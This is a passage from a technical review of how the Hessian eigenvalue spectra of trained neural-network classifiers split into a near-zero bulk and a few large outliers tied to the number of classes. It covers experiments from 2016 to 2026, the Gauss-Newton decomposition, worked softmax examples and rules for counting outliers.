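They then trained networks on a simpler problem, telling apart points drawn from two round Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The five networks each had two hidden layers, with 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 units per layer, giving 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 parameters. Two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest. Enlarging the network only added eigenvalues at or near zero, so the two outliers fell from 11 percent of the eigenvalues in the smallest network to less than half a percent in the largest. The same two-part spectrum appeared when they trained with mean squared error instead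 of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

A single spectrum might be a fluke of the random starting weights, so the group trained one network more than 5,000 times from different starting points and recorded how much its largest eigenvalue varied. They then widened the clusters while keeping their centres fixed. As the clusters merged, the network could no longer separate them perfectly, and the top two eigenvalues grew by much more than the variation between runs. The weights stayed about the same size overall, so larger weights alone cannot explain the growth.

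They concluded from these results that the outliers depend on the data and the bulk on the size of the network. But the experiment could not show what determined the number of outliers, because it had two classes, two clusters, two input coordinates and two outputs, and any of these would have matched that number.

### As many outliers as clusters

A year later, Sagun and colleagues varied the number of classes. They argued from the structure of the Hessian that it should have about k large eigenvalues after training if the data fall into k classes and the examples within each class are similar. To test this, they trained networks with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 units and k outputs on k Gaussian clusters, one for each class, with k = 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50.

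One paper ranked the eigenvalues by size and found a visible gap near the top. It reported that the number of eigenvalues above the gap exactly matched the number of classes. The match is less exact in the paper's appendix, where three counting rules often give different numbers. Still, the number of large eigenvalues clearly rises with the number of classes.

The design rules out two of the earlier explanations for the outlier count, the number of inputs and the size of the network. The number of inputs stayed at 100 throughout, and the network grew by only 37 percent, from 4,022 parameters with two classes to 5,510 with fifty, while the number of classes rose 25-fold. But clusters, labels and outputs all increased together, so the experiment can't show which of them determines the outlier count. An experiment that gave several clusters the same label could separate their effects.

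For comparison, the paper also includes logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers. With a single Gaussian cluster as input, its spectrum had a continuous bulk and no outliers. With two clusters, one large eigenvalue appeared beyond the bulk, whereas the small networks of 2016 had two. This is a useful control because it links the outlier to the second cluster in a model simple enough to analyse by hand.

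In the other main experiment, the group held the data fixed at 1,000 MNIST digits and varied the size of the network. They trained four networks, each with one hidden layer of 10, 30, 50 or 70 units, using the same step size and number of steps. The smallest had 7,960 parameters and the largest 55,660. The group computed the exact Hessian at the end of training and plotted each network's 120 largest eigenvalues. The steep part of the curve had the same shape in all four. This result on real images agrees with the one from the synthetic clusters, where the eigenvalues added by extra parameters also went into the bulk.

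Some negative eigenvalues remained after training, all far smaller in magnitude than the positive outliers. They kept roughly the same share of the spectrum as the hidden layer grew, so their number increased with the size of the network, while the number of outliers did not. The group had trained well past the point where the loss seemed to stop improving, so the negative eigenvalues were not simply a result of stopping early.

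A Hessian describes the loss only near one point. To find out whether the flatness extends further, Sagun and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They took 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000 images, then another 25,000 with batches of 32. The second stage raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The loss never rose to form a barrier along the straight line between the weights at the end of each stage. They took this as evidence that small and large batches can lead to the same broad, flat region. But the second stage started where the first had ended, so the test gives little evidence about two networks trained separately. They also did not compute AlexNet's spectrum; its Hessian would have been far too large for their exact method.

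### Networks with millions of parameters

At the end of 2017, the evidence for one outlier per class came from networks with at most tens of thousands of parameters, while the classifiers in practical use had tens or hundreds of millions. In 2018, Papyan wrote that it was far from clear whether the pattern would appear in networks of that size, and set out to check.

Papyan trained two standard architectures, VGG11 and ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). VGG11 is a stack of convolutional layers, and ResNet-18 adds shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. For each network and data set, Papyan prepared training sets of 20 sizes, starting at 10 images per class, tried 100 initial learning rates on each, and kept the network with the lowest test error. Papyan therefore measured the spectra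 of carefully tuned networks, whereas the earlier spectra came from small networks trained with plain methods and a fixed step size.

The VGG11 spectra had both a bulk, with a huge concentration of eigenvalues at zero, and outliers, a small number of large, isolated eigenvalues. As in the small networks, a few negative eigenvalues sometimes remained after hundreds of passes through the training data.

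Papyan also measured the Hessian of the loss on the test images, which the earlier papers had not done. This Hessian uses the same weights but averages over 10,000 images that were not used in training. Its spectrum differed clearly in scale from the training spectrum, but it also had a bulk and outliers. The outliers are therefore not merely a product of the particular images the network was fitted to.

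The evidence for one outlier per class is weaker than it looks, because MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 all have ten classes. Papyan presented the VGG11 results again in 2020 and stated plainly that there were ten outliers, but all the spectra in the figure came from ten-class problems. Such spectra show that the number of outliers is stable across data sets, but not that it would change with the number of classes. The small synthetic networks remain the better evidence for that. Papyan's procedure also always extracts as many eigenvalues as there are classes. As a partial safeguard, Papyan published the VGG11 spectra a second time without that step.

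Ghorbani and colleagues independently reached the same scale at almost the same time. They measured the spectra of a ResNet-32 with 460,000 parameters and a VGG-11 with over 10 million on CIFAR-10, and of a ResNet-18 with over 11 million on ImageNet. Their method estimates the whole spectral density, so it doesn't assume a number of outliers in advance.

The small digit classifier used to check the estimator resembled the 2017 networks, with 1,000 training digits and a hidden layer of 20 units. Its exact spectrum had a bulk from about −0.2 to 0.4 and outliers from 0.4 to about 10. A second group, using its own code, had therefore found the same structure without relying on estimates.

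In the large networks, more than 99.99 percent of the eigenvalues were close to zero for almost all of training. This agrees with the results from small networks, but it doesn't determine the number of outliers. In a network with 11 million parameters, the remaining 0.01 percent could be as many as 1,100 eigenvalues, enough for one outlier for each of ImageNet's thousand classes. The plots don't determine the number either, because 90 Lanczos steps cannot show a thousand outliers separately. The bell curves in the estimate are also about 0.003 wide, so the estimate can't distinguish an eigenvalue of exactly zero from one slightly above or below.

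The earlier finding of prominent outliers held only partly in later measurements. Outliers were prominent in networks without batch normalisation but much less so in networks with it. Papyan's VGG11 had batch normalisation and still showed outliers, so batch normalisation does not always remove them.

The other concerned negative eigenvalues. In the ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues added up to 0.434 in the units of the estimate, nearly as much as the 0.449 for the positive ones. The sums of squares, which give more weight to large eigenvalues, were 0.025 for the negative ones and 0.036 for the positive. On CIFAR-10, the sums of squares were 0.025 and 0.179, a much greater imbalance and closer to what Sagun and colleagues had seen. Ghorbani and colleagues suspected that the imbalance was due to the small data sets. A network can classify every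 training image in MNIST or CIFAR-10 correctly and reach something like a minimum, but even a much larger network than theirs would not get the loss on ImageNet down to zero.

On CIFAR-10, Ghorbani and colleagues softened the labels slightly, setting the target probability for the correct class a little below 1. With ordinary labels, a network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep reducing its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its logits, so the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. Softened labels avoid this, so the spectra from the end of training come from a loss that has a minimum to approach. Neither Sagun's group nor Papyan describes softening labels, which is one reason to compare the shapes of the spectra rather than the sizes of the eigenvalues.

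### Small networks again, in 2026

In 2026 several researchers returned to small networks, where they could examine individual eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Arjevani repeated Sagun's synthetic experiments, first with two Gaussian clusters and then with k, using a network with two hidden ReLU layers and a more modern initialisation and optimiser (Adam). The large bulk and the few positive outliers appeared again, and they remained when Arjevani increased the number of input dimensions, widened the clusters or switched to squared loss.

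A small training set can give part of the Hessian many zero eigenvalues, because each example contributes only a few directions of curvature. The 2016 and 2017 experiments on MNIST used only 1,000 examples and networks with more parameters than that, so the shortage of data might have produced much of the bulk. Arjevani removed this doubt by finding that the bulk persists when the examples far outnumber the parameters, and also in the Hessian of the expected loss, which is the average loss over the entire distribution the examples come from.

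Arjevani also points out a problem that affects most of the measurements, including the exact ones. Automatic differentiation ignores the kinks in ReLU units, where the slope jumps. For example, suppose a single unit outputs x − w when this is positive and zero otherwise, and its output is averaged over inputs x from a standard normal distribution. For any one input, the output is piecewise linear in w, so automatic differentiation gives a second derivative of zero, and the average of these second derivatives is also zero. But changing w moves the kink past some of the inputs, so the average output is a smooth curve in w, and its true second derivative at w = 0 is about 0.4.

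The Hessian of the loss on a finite training set does have these zeros between the kinks, so it is correct to compute it with them. But it may be a poor guide to the curvature of the expected loss, however large the training set is. The published spectra of ReLU networks leave out the contribution from the kinks, so they can't show how large it is. Arjevani included it, checked the calculations numerically, and still found the bulk and outliers in the small networks.

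Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, measured a two-layer fully connected network on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In both, a clear gap separated the nine largest eigenvalues, one fewer than the number of classes, from the rest. They report no clear gap for a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, and its top eigenvectors kept changing direction quickly as the weights moved. This network differed from the other convolutional one in both depth and normalisation, so the comparison alone can't show which was responsible.

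Kühn and Rosenow trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 units on CIFAR-10. They computed the 5,000 leading eigenvectors of its Hessian, out of 410,880, which is more than are needed to count the outliers. The first nine formed a separate group. Roughly 900 more directions of relatively high curvature followed before the eigenvectors began to resemble those of the bulk.

That second boundary was sharp only because Kühn and Rosenow had rescaled the images so that the 100 directions of greatest variation had equal variance. With the original variances, the change was gradual. They also drew the boundary by comparing the eigenvectors with those of a simplified network, not by looking for a gap in the eigenvalues, so their 900 doesn't conflict with counts of outliers. It does show that the spectrum below the top nine eigenvalues isn't uniform, which a histogram dominated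 by a spike at zero would hide. The network's test accuracy was only 53 percent.

### Newer and larger architectures

Recent measurements of larger image classifiers are fewer and cruder. In *Hessian Surgery*, Vigna and Bontemps (2026) studied a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters. It was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, whereas the networks in the earlier studies were trained from random weights. It reached a test accuracy of 84.9 percent.

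Vigna and Bontemps list ten values from a ten-step Lanczos run on 128 images. The first eight fall from 828.6 to 20.5, the ninth is close to zero, and the tenth is −1.1. The first eight are far above their figure for a typical bulk eigenvalue, 0.0134. They treat the ninth as a borderline case, consistent with nine outliers for ten classes, and attribute the tenth to noise from the small batch.

The list shows that at least eight eigenvalues are 20.5 or larger, because, apart from rounding error, the Lanczos method guarantees that the k-th largest number it returns is no larger than the k-th largest eigenvalue. Ten steps don't simply return the ten largest eigenvalues, so the last two numbers are probably not the ninth- and tenth-largest. There could be a ninth or tenth outlier that ten steps were too few to find.

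The small batch also adds uncertainty. The largest eigenvalue varied by a factor of about 1.5 between repeated runs. Vigna and Bontemps found that the space spanned by the top nine eigenvectors for 128 images differed by 24 degrees on average from the space for 512 images. Fine-tuning evidently does not prevent large outliers, but counting all of them in this network would require more images and a longer run.

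There is even less evidence for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, estimated spectra for a small vision transformer and a ResNet-18, both trained on ImageNet. Both spectra were mainly positive, with large positive outliers. Smaller experiments gave the same result across several optimisers, with and without data augmentation, and after fine-tuning. Gabdullin studied whether the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues predicts generalisation, and did not compare the number of outliers with the number of classes.

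Gabdullin also describes an exception, a vision transformer trained by another group that had a large negative section in its spectrum although it classified 88 percent of ImageNet images correctly. Gabdullin produced a similar spectrum by training a small transformer with AdaHessian, an optimiser that rescales the gradient using estimates of the Hessian's diagonal. The small transformer's spectrum was mainly positive after 86 passes through the data and mainly negative after 87.

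The paper attributes the large negative eigenvalues to operations that alter the gradient during training, such as rescaling or clipping it, but acknowledges that this can't be verified for the other group's model. This explanation is incomplete at best, because the Hessian depends only on the loss, the data and the current weights, so clipping could affect the spectrum only by leading training to different weights. Whatever the cause, a well-performing classifier can have large negative eigenvalues, so the mainly positive spectra of the early experiments were not a general rule.

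The largest networks measured so far are language models. *HessFormer* (2025) introduced software that distributes the calculations across GPUs and applied it to a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. It used only ten Lanczos steps, because ghost eigenvalues appeared beyond that, and did not repeat the runs with different data or starting vectors. Runs this short can reveal a few extreme eigenvalues, but they cannot show whether there are thousands of outliers. Almost all the evidence linking outliers to classes still comes from image classifiers and synthetic clusters, most with about ten classes.

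## Why do classes produce outliers?

Most of the classifiers in these measurements compute one logit per class, and their loss depends on the parameters only through those logits. By the chain rule, one part of the Hessian is therefore an average of outer products of gradient-like vectors. In a trained classifier, the vectors from one class share a direction. The shared part produces one large eigenvalue per class, while the differences between the vectors are spread over many directions and contribute only small eigenvalues.

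### The Hessian as G plus E

Take a single example with logits z₁, …, z_C and loss ℓ. A parameter can change the loss only by changing the logits, so the slope along parameter θᵢ is

∂ℓ/∂θᵢ = Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂θᵢ).

Both factors depend on the parameters, so by the product rule the second derivative has two sums:

∂²ℓ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ (∂zₖ/∂θᵢ)(∂²ℓ/∂zₖ∂zₗ)(∂zₗ/∂θⱼ) + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ)(∂²zₖ/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ).

The average of the first sum over all N examples is the Gauss-Newton term G, and the average of the second is the residual term E, so the Hessian is G + E. G contains only first derivatives of the logits, and E contains their second derivatives. (Several papers write H for E, which invites confusion with the Hessian itself.)

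With softmax and cross-entropy, the derivatives with respect to the logits are simple. The first derivative is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the probability of class k and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second derivatives form the C × C matrix

A = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

with pₖ(1 − pₖ) on the diagonal and −pₖpₗ elsewhere. For the earlier three-class example, with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, A is [[0.22, −0.16, −0.06], [−0.16, 0.18, −0.02], [−0.06, −0.02, 0.08]]. Each row sums to zero because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss. The correct label doesn't appear in A at all, so it affects G only through the probabilities that the network has learned.

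For any list a of changes to the C logits, aᵀAa is the variance of those changes when class k is drawn with probability pₖ. The curvature of G along a direction v is the variance of the logit changes per unit step along v, averaged over the training examples. Variances are never negative, so G has no negative eigenvalues. The curvature along v is large if, on many examples, a step in that direction pushes apart the logits of classes that still have appreciable probability.

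A has rank at most C − 1, so G has at most N(C − 1) nonzero eigenvalues. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this bound is 450,000, so rank alone doesn't explain why only about ten eigenvalues are large.

In the 2018 study of large networks, Papyan estimated the spectra of the Hessian, G and E for a VGG11 trained on 5,000 MNIST digits per class. G had outliers at about the same positions as the Hessian's, while E had none but supplied most of the bulk. The result was the same when the Hessian was computed from the loss on the test images.

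A standard inequality explains why outliers of G can survive when E is added. Adding E raises the k-th largest eigenvalue of G by at most E's largest eigenvalue, and lowers it by at most the size of E's most negative one. If G has an outlier at 10 and all of E's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, the Hessian has a matching eigenvalue between 9 and 11. The inequality does not guarantee that outliers survive once G's top eigenvalues are no larger than E's. Papyan saw G grow and then shrink during the training of VGG11 on CIFAR-10, until it was negligible compared with E. These measurements contradict a 2017 suggestion by Sagun and colleagues that E would nearly vanish because the errors pₖ − yₖ might be uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the logits.

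### Ten classes by hand

Softmax regression is a classifier without hidden layers, in which logit k is the dot product of the input with a weight vector wₖ. The logits are linear in the weights, so their second derivatives are zero. E is therefore zero and the Hessian equals G, which makes it possible to calculate the whole spectrum.

Suppose the C classes are equally common and every example of class c is the same input μ_c. These C inputs are mutually orthogonal unit vectors. Suppose also that the model gives each example's true class probability 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other C − 1 classes. Gradient descent from zero weights preserves this symmetry at every step, as ε falls from (C − 1)/C towards zero.

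The derivative of logit k with respect to wₖ is the input itself, so an example of class c adds curvature only to weight changes along μ_c. Because the inputs are orthogonal, the classes don't interact. Each class contributes the eigenvalues of its own matrix A, divided by C. The eigenvectors of A are changes to the logits:

- Raising the true class's logit by 1 and lowering every other logit by 1/(C − 1) has the eigenvalue ε(1 − ε)C/(C − 1).
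- Leaving the true class's logit alone and changing the others by amounts that sum to zero has the eigenvalue ε/(C − 1). There are C − 2 independent changes of this sort.
- Adding the same number to every logit has the eigenvalue 0.

For C = 10 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give ten eigenvalues of 0.01 and eighty of about 0.0011. If the inputs have 100 coordinates, the model has 1,000 weights, so the other 910 eigenvalues are zero.

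As training lowers ε, the two groups separate:

| ε | Ten larger eigenvalues | Eighty smaller eigenvalues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (all classes equally likely) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.0056 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0011 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 | 9.9 |

At the start all ninety eigenvalues are equal. As the model becomes confident, they separate into ten larger and eighty smaller ones, and the ratio between the two groups, C(1 − ε), grows towards C. The directions with the ten larger eigenvalues change the model's confidence in the right answer, one class at a time. The other eighty only move the leftover probability between wrong classes, which hardly affects the loss once little of that probability remains.

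This calculation assumes identical examples within each class and orthogonal classes, so it is only an illustration and doesn't explain deep networks. It shows that the softmax factor can single out C directions from a larger set that the classes define.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) analysed the two-class version in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. Their data are two Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1, in the limit where the clusters shrink to points. With d input coordinates the model has 2d weights, but the loss depends on only two numbers, the gap between the two logits at each centre, so it is exactly flat in 2d − 2 directions. They solved gradient descent in the limit of small steps and found that both gaps eventually grow like the logarithm of ηt, where η is the learning rate and t the training time. Both nonzero Hessian eigenvalues approach 1/(ηt).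 This agrees with the formulas above, which give two eigenvalues of ε(1 − ε) for C = 2, because ε is close to 1/(ηt) late in training.

With two classes, this model has no smaller nonzero eigenvalues, so it can't show one large eigenvalue per class separating from the rest. Gur-Ari and colleagues describe the general case in a footnote. With k classes and orthogonal centres, the Hessian has k(k − 1) nonzero eigenvalues, and k of them come to dominate during training.

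Further simulations used 2, 5 and 10 classes with 1,000 input coordinates. Giving the clusters a small width filled the bulk with small nonzero eigenvalues and left the top ones in place. Adding a bias to each logit made one of the top k eigenvalues smaller than the others, where k is the number of classes. In the ten-class example at ε = 0.1, a bias raises nine of the ten large eigenvalues to about 0.028 and leaves the tenth at 0.01.

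The same researchers tested whether the number of outliers follows the labels or the clusters in the images. The synthetic experiments of 2017 could not separate the two because clusters, labels and outputs had all increased together. They relabelled the MNIST digits as even or odd, so that ten kinds of image shared two labels, and found only two large eigenvalues. Then they shuffled the original labels at random, which removed any relation between label and image. The network could still reach very high training accuracy, and there were still ten large eigenvalues. They report only the counts, not the spectra, but both results suggest that the number of outliers follows the labels the network has to produce, regardless of how the images cluster.

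### Papyan's groups and clusters

In a deep network, the derivatives of the logits depend on all the weights and differ between examples, so the hand calculation needs a counterpart that uses measured derivatives. Papyan (2019) provided one in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*.

Earlier work had called G the covariance of the gradients. Papyan pointed out that it is an uncentred second moment, meaning that the mean is not subtracted. For example, numbers with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 have a variance of 1, but the average of their squares is 101. Similarly, if the vectors that make up G have large means, those means produce large eigenvalues.

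To find the vectors, Papyan factored the softmax matrix as

A = (I − 1pᵀ)ᵀ diag(p) (I − 1pᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. This turns G into an average of outer products, with one vector for every example i and logit k:

δᵢₖ = √pₖ (∇zₖ − Σₗ pₗ∇zₗ), G = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ δᵢₖδᵢₖᵀ.

δᵢₖ is √pₖ times the difference between the gradient of logit k with respect to the parameters and the probability-weighted average of all C logit gradients. Apart from its sign and the factor √pₖ, it is the gradient that the loss would have on example i if the label were k. G therefore includes gradients for the wrong labels as well as the right one, which is another difference from the covariance of the ordinary gradients.

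Each vector has three indices: the example, its true class c, and the logit k. For each pair of c and k, Papyan first averaged the vectors over all examples of class c, which gives C² group means m_{c,k}. He then averaged the group means of each class c over the C − 1 wrong logits, which gives C cluster centres m_c.

Every second moment is the outer product of a mean with itself plus a covariance. Applying this rule at both stages splits G exactly into four parts. With equally common classes,

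G = (1/C) Σ_c m_{c,c}m_{c,c}ᵀ + ((C − 1)/C) Σ_c m_c m_cᵀ + ((C − 1)/C) Σ_c S_c + (1/C) Σ_c Σₖ S_{c,k}.

Here S_c is the covariance of class c's group means around their cluster centre, leaving out the group with k = c, and S_{c,k} is the covariance of the individual vectors around their group mean. The ten-class softmax regression, with ε = 0.1, shows what each part does:

| Part of G | Source of the curvature | Nonzero eigenvalues in the example |
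|---|---|---|
| m_{c,c} | mean gradient for the true label | ten of 0.001 |
| m_c | cluster centres | ten of 0.009 |
| S_c | group means around their centres | eighty of about 0.0011 |
| S_{c,k} | individual examples around their group means | none |

In this example, the first two parts have the same eigenvectors, so their eigenvalues add up to the 0.01 found before. The last part is zero because all the examples of a class are identical. The true-label part shrinks as the network fits the training examples, because their gradients approach zero. The cluster centres are then the source of the C outliers, which is Papyan's main finding for deep networks. In a later test with slightly different weights, Papyan subtracted the class-mean part from G and the outliers disappeared.

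The cluster centres also let us predict the outliers without power iteration. Their part of G is a P × P matrix, but it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a C × C Gram matrix, whose entry for classes c and d is the scaled dot product ((C − 1)/C) m_c·m_d. For ten classes, this matrix is 10 × 10, however large the network is.

Each example's contribution to its cluster centre is a single weighted sum of logit gradients, which one backward pass can compute. Computing all the centres therefore takes about as much work as computing one gradient over the training set. Papyan's subspace iteration took 1,280 Hessian-vector products to find the same number of eigenvalues. The centres also approximately span the top subspace, so they give its directions as well as the sizes of the eigenvalues.

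Papyan tested the predictions on VGG11, ResNet-18 and DenseNet40, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same range of sample sizes and learning rates as the 2018 study. For VGG11, Papyan compared the ten largest eigenvalues of G with the predictions from the Gram matrix across data sets and sample sizes, and for ResNet-18, plotted the eigenvalues of the separate parts over the estimated spectrum of G. In both networks, the cluster centres accounted for the outliers, with small deviations.

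The Gram matrix gives a lower bound on the top eigenvalues of G, because the three parts that the prediction leaves out have no negative eigenvalues and adding them can only raise the top ones. In the worked example, it gives 0.009 instead of 0.01. In real networks, the scatter of individual examples also contributes to the deviations. Random matrix theory has tools for calculating how far noise displaces an outlier. Papyan connects the deviations to this theory but doesn't do the calculation. The predictions are also for G, so E can shift the Hessian's outliers further.

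Papyan says the cluster centres dominate because the group means lie close to their centre, compared with the distances between centres. The worked example suggests that they need not lie very close. Each group mean in that example is about as far from its centre as the centre is from zero. The centre still produces an eigenvalue about eight times larger than those from the deviations, because all nine groups of a class share the centre, while their deviations from it spread over eight directions.

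The evidence is more limited for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Papyan trained a VGG16 and a ResNet50, one on 600 images per class and the other on the full data set (the text and captions disagree about which). Papyan then picked ten classes at random and plotted their group means with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points in a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the plot can reveal clusters but not how tight they are. Most group means gathered around the centre of their true class, but the true-label means did not. On the smaller data sets, the true-label means lay together near zero. Papyan suggests that these gradients were still sizeable on ImageNet because training had not converged. Papyan compared predicted eigenvalues with measured ones only on data sets with ten classes.

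The t-SNE pictures also show that the group means clustered by logit early in training and by the true class of the images later. At first, the vectors for the logit "dog" lay together whether the images showed dogs, cats or lorries. The change came around epoch 18 for ResNet50 and epoch 10 for VGG16, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The timing is approximate because Papyan plotted only epochs 1, 10, 18, 33 and 350.

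### Outliers without classes in the data

Clustering by logit can also produce outliers, and Fort and Ganguli (2019) built an explanation on it in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*. They measured the cosine of the angle between pairs of plain logit gradients ∇zₖ, without Papyan's weighting or subtraction. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

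Fort and Ganguli found that a logit's gradients on different examples pointed in similar directions, whatever the examples' classes. The similarity was slightly greater when both examples belonged to that logit's class. Gradients of different logits were nearly at right angles. These patterns held in fully connected and convolutional networks, with ReLU and tanh units, on several data sets, at initialisation and after training.

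They therefore wrote each logit gradient as a mean cₖ, common to all examples, plus a residual specific to the example. They neglected E, partly because Papyan had already traced the outliers to G, and partly because in very wide networks the logits are nearly linear in the weights. If the residuals are independent of the probabilities, the cross terms average out, and G is approximately

Σₖ Σₗ Āₖₗ cₖcₗᵀ + noise,

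where Ā is the average of the softmax matrix A over the examples. The first term has only a few nonzero eigenvalues, and the noise has a continuous bulk. Random matrix theory describes what happens to such a sum. If the few eigenvalues are large enough compared with the noise, they remain outside the bulk as outliers. If the noise grows past a threshold, the bulk swallows them. The change is known as the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

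To test the idea, Fort and Ganguli replaced the means, residuals and logits with independent draws from Gaussian distributions, for 300 examples, 10 classes and 1,000 parameters. They chose the scales so that gradients of the same logit had an average cosine of 0.67, as in their real networks, and the highest predicted probability averaged 0.94. Then they assigned labels to give 95 percent accuracy.

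The resulting matrix had a bulk and nine outliers, even though it was built without a network, images or clusters of similar examples. The model also reproduced other observations about trained networks, including a top eigenvalue that rises and then falls, and a gradient that lies mostly along the top eigenvectors.

There are nine outliers, one fewer than the number of classes, because the rows of A sum to zero on every example. The rows of Ā therefore sum to zero too, so the rank of Ā is at most C − 1. Fort and Ganguli say that means of unequal length would give C outliers, but they don't show the data. It is hard to see how, because changing the lengths can't raise the rank of the first term, so a tenth outlier would have to come from the noise.

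In both explanations, the outliers come from G and appear because many vectors have a large common part. Papyan's decomposition is exact for any network and assumes no distribution for the gradients, but Papyan relies on measurements to show that the cluster centres dominate. Fort and Ganguli derive the outliers from a few statistical properties, but they treat the logits as independent of the logit gradients. In a real network both depend on the same inputs and weights, so this independence can hold only approximately.

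They also appear to disagree about trained networks, where Papyan saw clustering by class and Fort and Ganguli still saw clustering by logit, largely because they used different vectors. Let gₖ(c) be the average gradient of logit k over the examples of class c, and suppose all these averages have the same length. Gradients of different logits are at right angles, as in the measurements, and gradients of the same logit on two different classes have cosine s, a little below 1.

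Early in training, all probabilities are about equal, so Papyan's group mean m_{c,k} is proportional to gₖ(c) minus its average over all logits. Two group means with the same logit but different classes have cosine s, while two with the same class but different logits have cosine −1/(C − 1), so the vectors cluster by logit. Late in training, nearly all the probability is on the true class, and for the wrong logits m_{c,k} is proportional to gₖ(c) − g_c(c). Group means of the same class share the term −g_c(c), and their cosine is ½. Group means with the same logit but different classes have a smaller cosine, s/2, so the vectors cluster by class, though not by a wide margin if s is close to 1.

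Under these assumptions, confident predictions are enough to produce the switch from clustering by logit to clustering by class that Papyan saw on ImageNet, even if the plain logit gradients never change. *Dissecting Hessian* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the Hessians of individual layers go through the same switch between initialisation and the minima.

Both mechanisms can operate at once, as they do when the toy model has a bias. The derivative of a logit with respect to its own bias is 1 on every example, so biases have perfect clustering by logit. In the ten-class example at ε = 0.1, this clustering alone would give nine eigenvalues of about 0.021 and no others. The orthogonal inputs alone give ten eigenvalues of 0.01 and eighty smaller ones. Together they give the nine eigenvalues of about 0.028 and the one of 0.01 that appeared with the bias.

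### From softmax regression to deep networks

The worked example assumed that all inputs of a class are identical and that different classes are orthogonal. Images don't satisfy these assumptions, but the features in the last layers of a well-trained classifier can come close. When training continues after the network fits its data, the last-layer features of each class often converge towards their mean while the class means spread out symmetrically, a pattern called neural collapse.

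Garrod and Keating (2024), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, calculated the Hessian for a model that replaces the early layers with freely trainable feature vectors, followed by several layers of weights. For cross-entropy and weak regularisation, they proved that at a collapsed solution each intermediate layer's part of the Hessian has C large eigenvalues, one slightly larger than the others. The next group of eigenvalues is smaller by a factor of about C, the same ratio as in the softmax regression when ε is small. The eigenvectors are combinations of the class means. The calculation covers an idealised network at the end of training, and in this model the collapsed solution is a critical point but not the global minimum.

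With squared loss, Garrod and Keating found C² equal eigenvalues instead. Replacing cross-entropy with squared loss in the softmax regression makes the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the logits the identity. The loss then curves equally in every direction in logit space, so no group of C eigenvalues is larger than the rest.

Sagun and colleagues (2016) and Arjevani (2026) found a few outliers in small networks trained with squared loss. One possible reason is that the features share a common direction. The logits are linear in the last layer's weights, so with squared loss that layer's block of the Hessian has one copy of the features' second-moment matrix for each of the C outputs, and every eigenvalue occurs C times. ReLU features are never negative, so they usually have a large mean, which gives their second-moment matrix one dominant eigenvalue. The last layer alone then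 contributes C equal outliers. The k-th largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian is at least as large as the k-th largest of this block, so the full Hessian has at least C eigenvalues of that size or larger.

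## Is the number of outliers C, C − 1 or closer to C²?

The number of outliers depends on the cutoff that separates them from the bulk. In the appendix to their 2017 paper, Sagun and colleagues set this cutoff in three ways. The gap rule ranks the eigenvalues and cuts at the largest difference between neighbours, while the ratio rule cuts at the largest ratio. For the elbow rule, a person looks at the ranked plot, sets a threshold where the steep part levels off, and counts the eigenvalues above it.

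These rules can give very different counts for the same spectrum. In the ten values that Vigna and Bontemps list for their ResNet-50, the largest drop is 267, from the second value to the third, so the gap rule gives two outliers. The largest ratio is between the eighth value, 20.5, and the ninth, which is about zero, so the ratio rule gives eight. Vigna and Bontemps put the number at C − 1, which is nine.

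The gap rule fails here because the outliers differ so much in size that the gaps between them are larger than the final drop to the bulk. The ratio rule has trouble among the smallest eigenvalues, where 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ differ by a factor of 1,000 although both are practically zero.

### Nineteen runs on Gaussian clusters

Sagun and colleagues applied the rules to 19 runs of their network with two hidden layers. Fifteen of the runs used ReLU units. Each cell below gives the counts from the gap, ratio and elbow rules, in that order.

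| Clusters | Gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | SGD, ten times the input covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 4, 2 | 3, 4, 2 | 2, 4, 2 |
| 5 | 6, 7, 5 | 6, 7, 7 | 5, 6, 5 |
| 10 | 11, 12, 10 | 2, 14, 15 | 2, 11, 9 |
| 20 | 4, 21, 21 | 2, 3, 21 | 20, 21, 19 |
| 50 | 50, 51, 49 | 50, 51, 49 | 50, 51, 49 |

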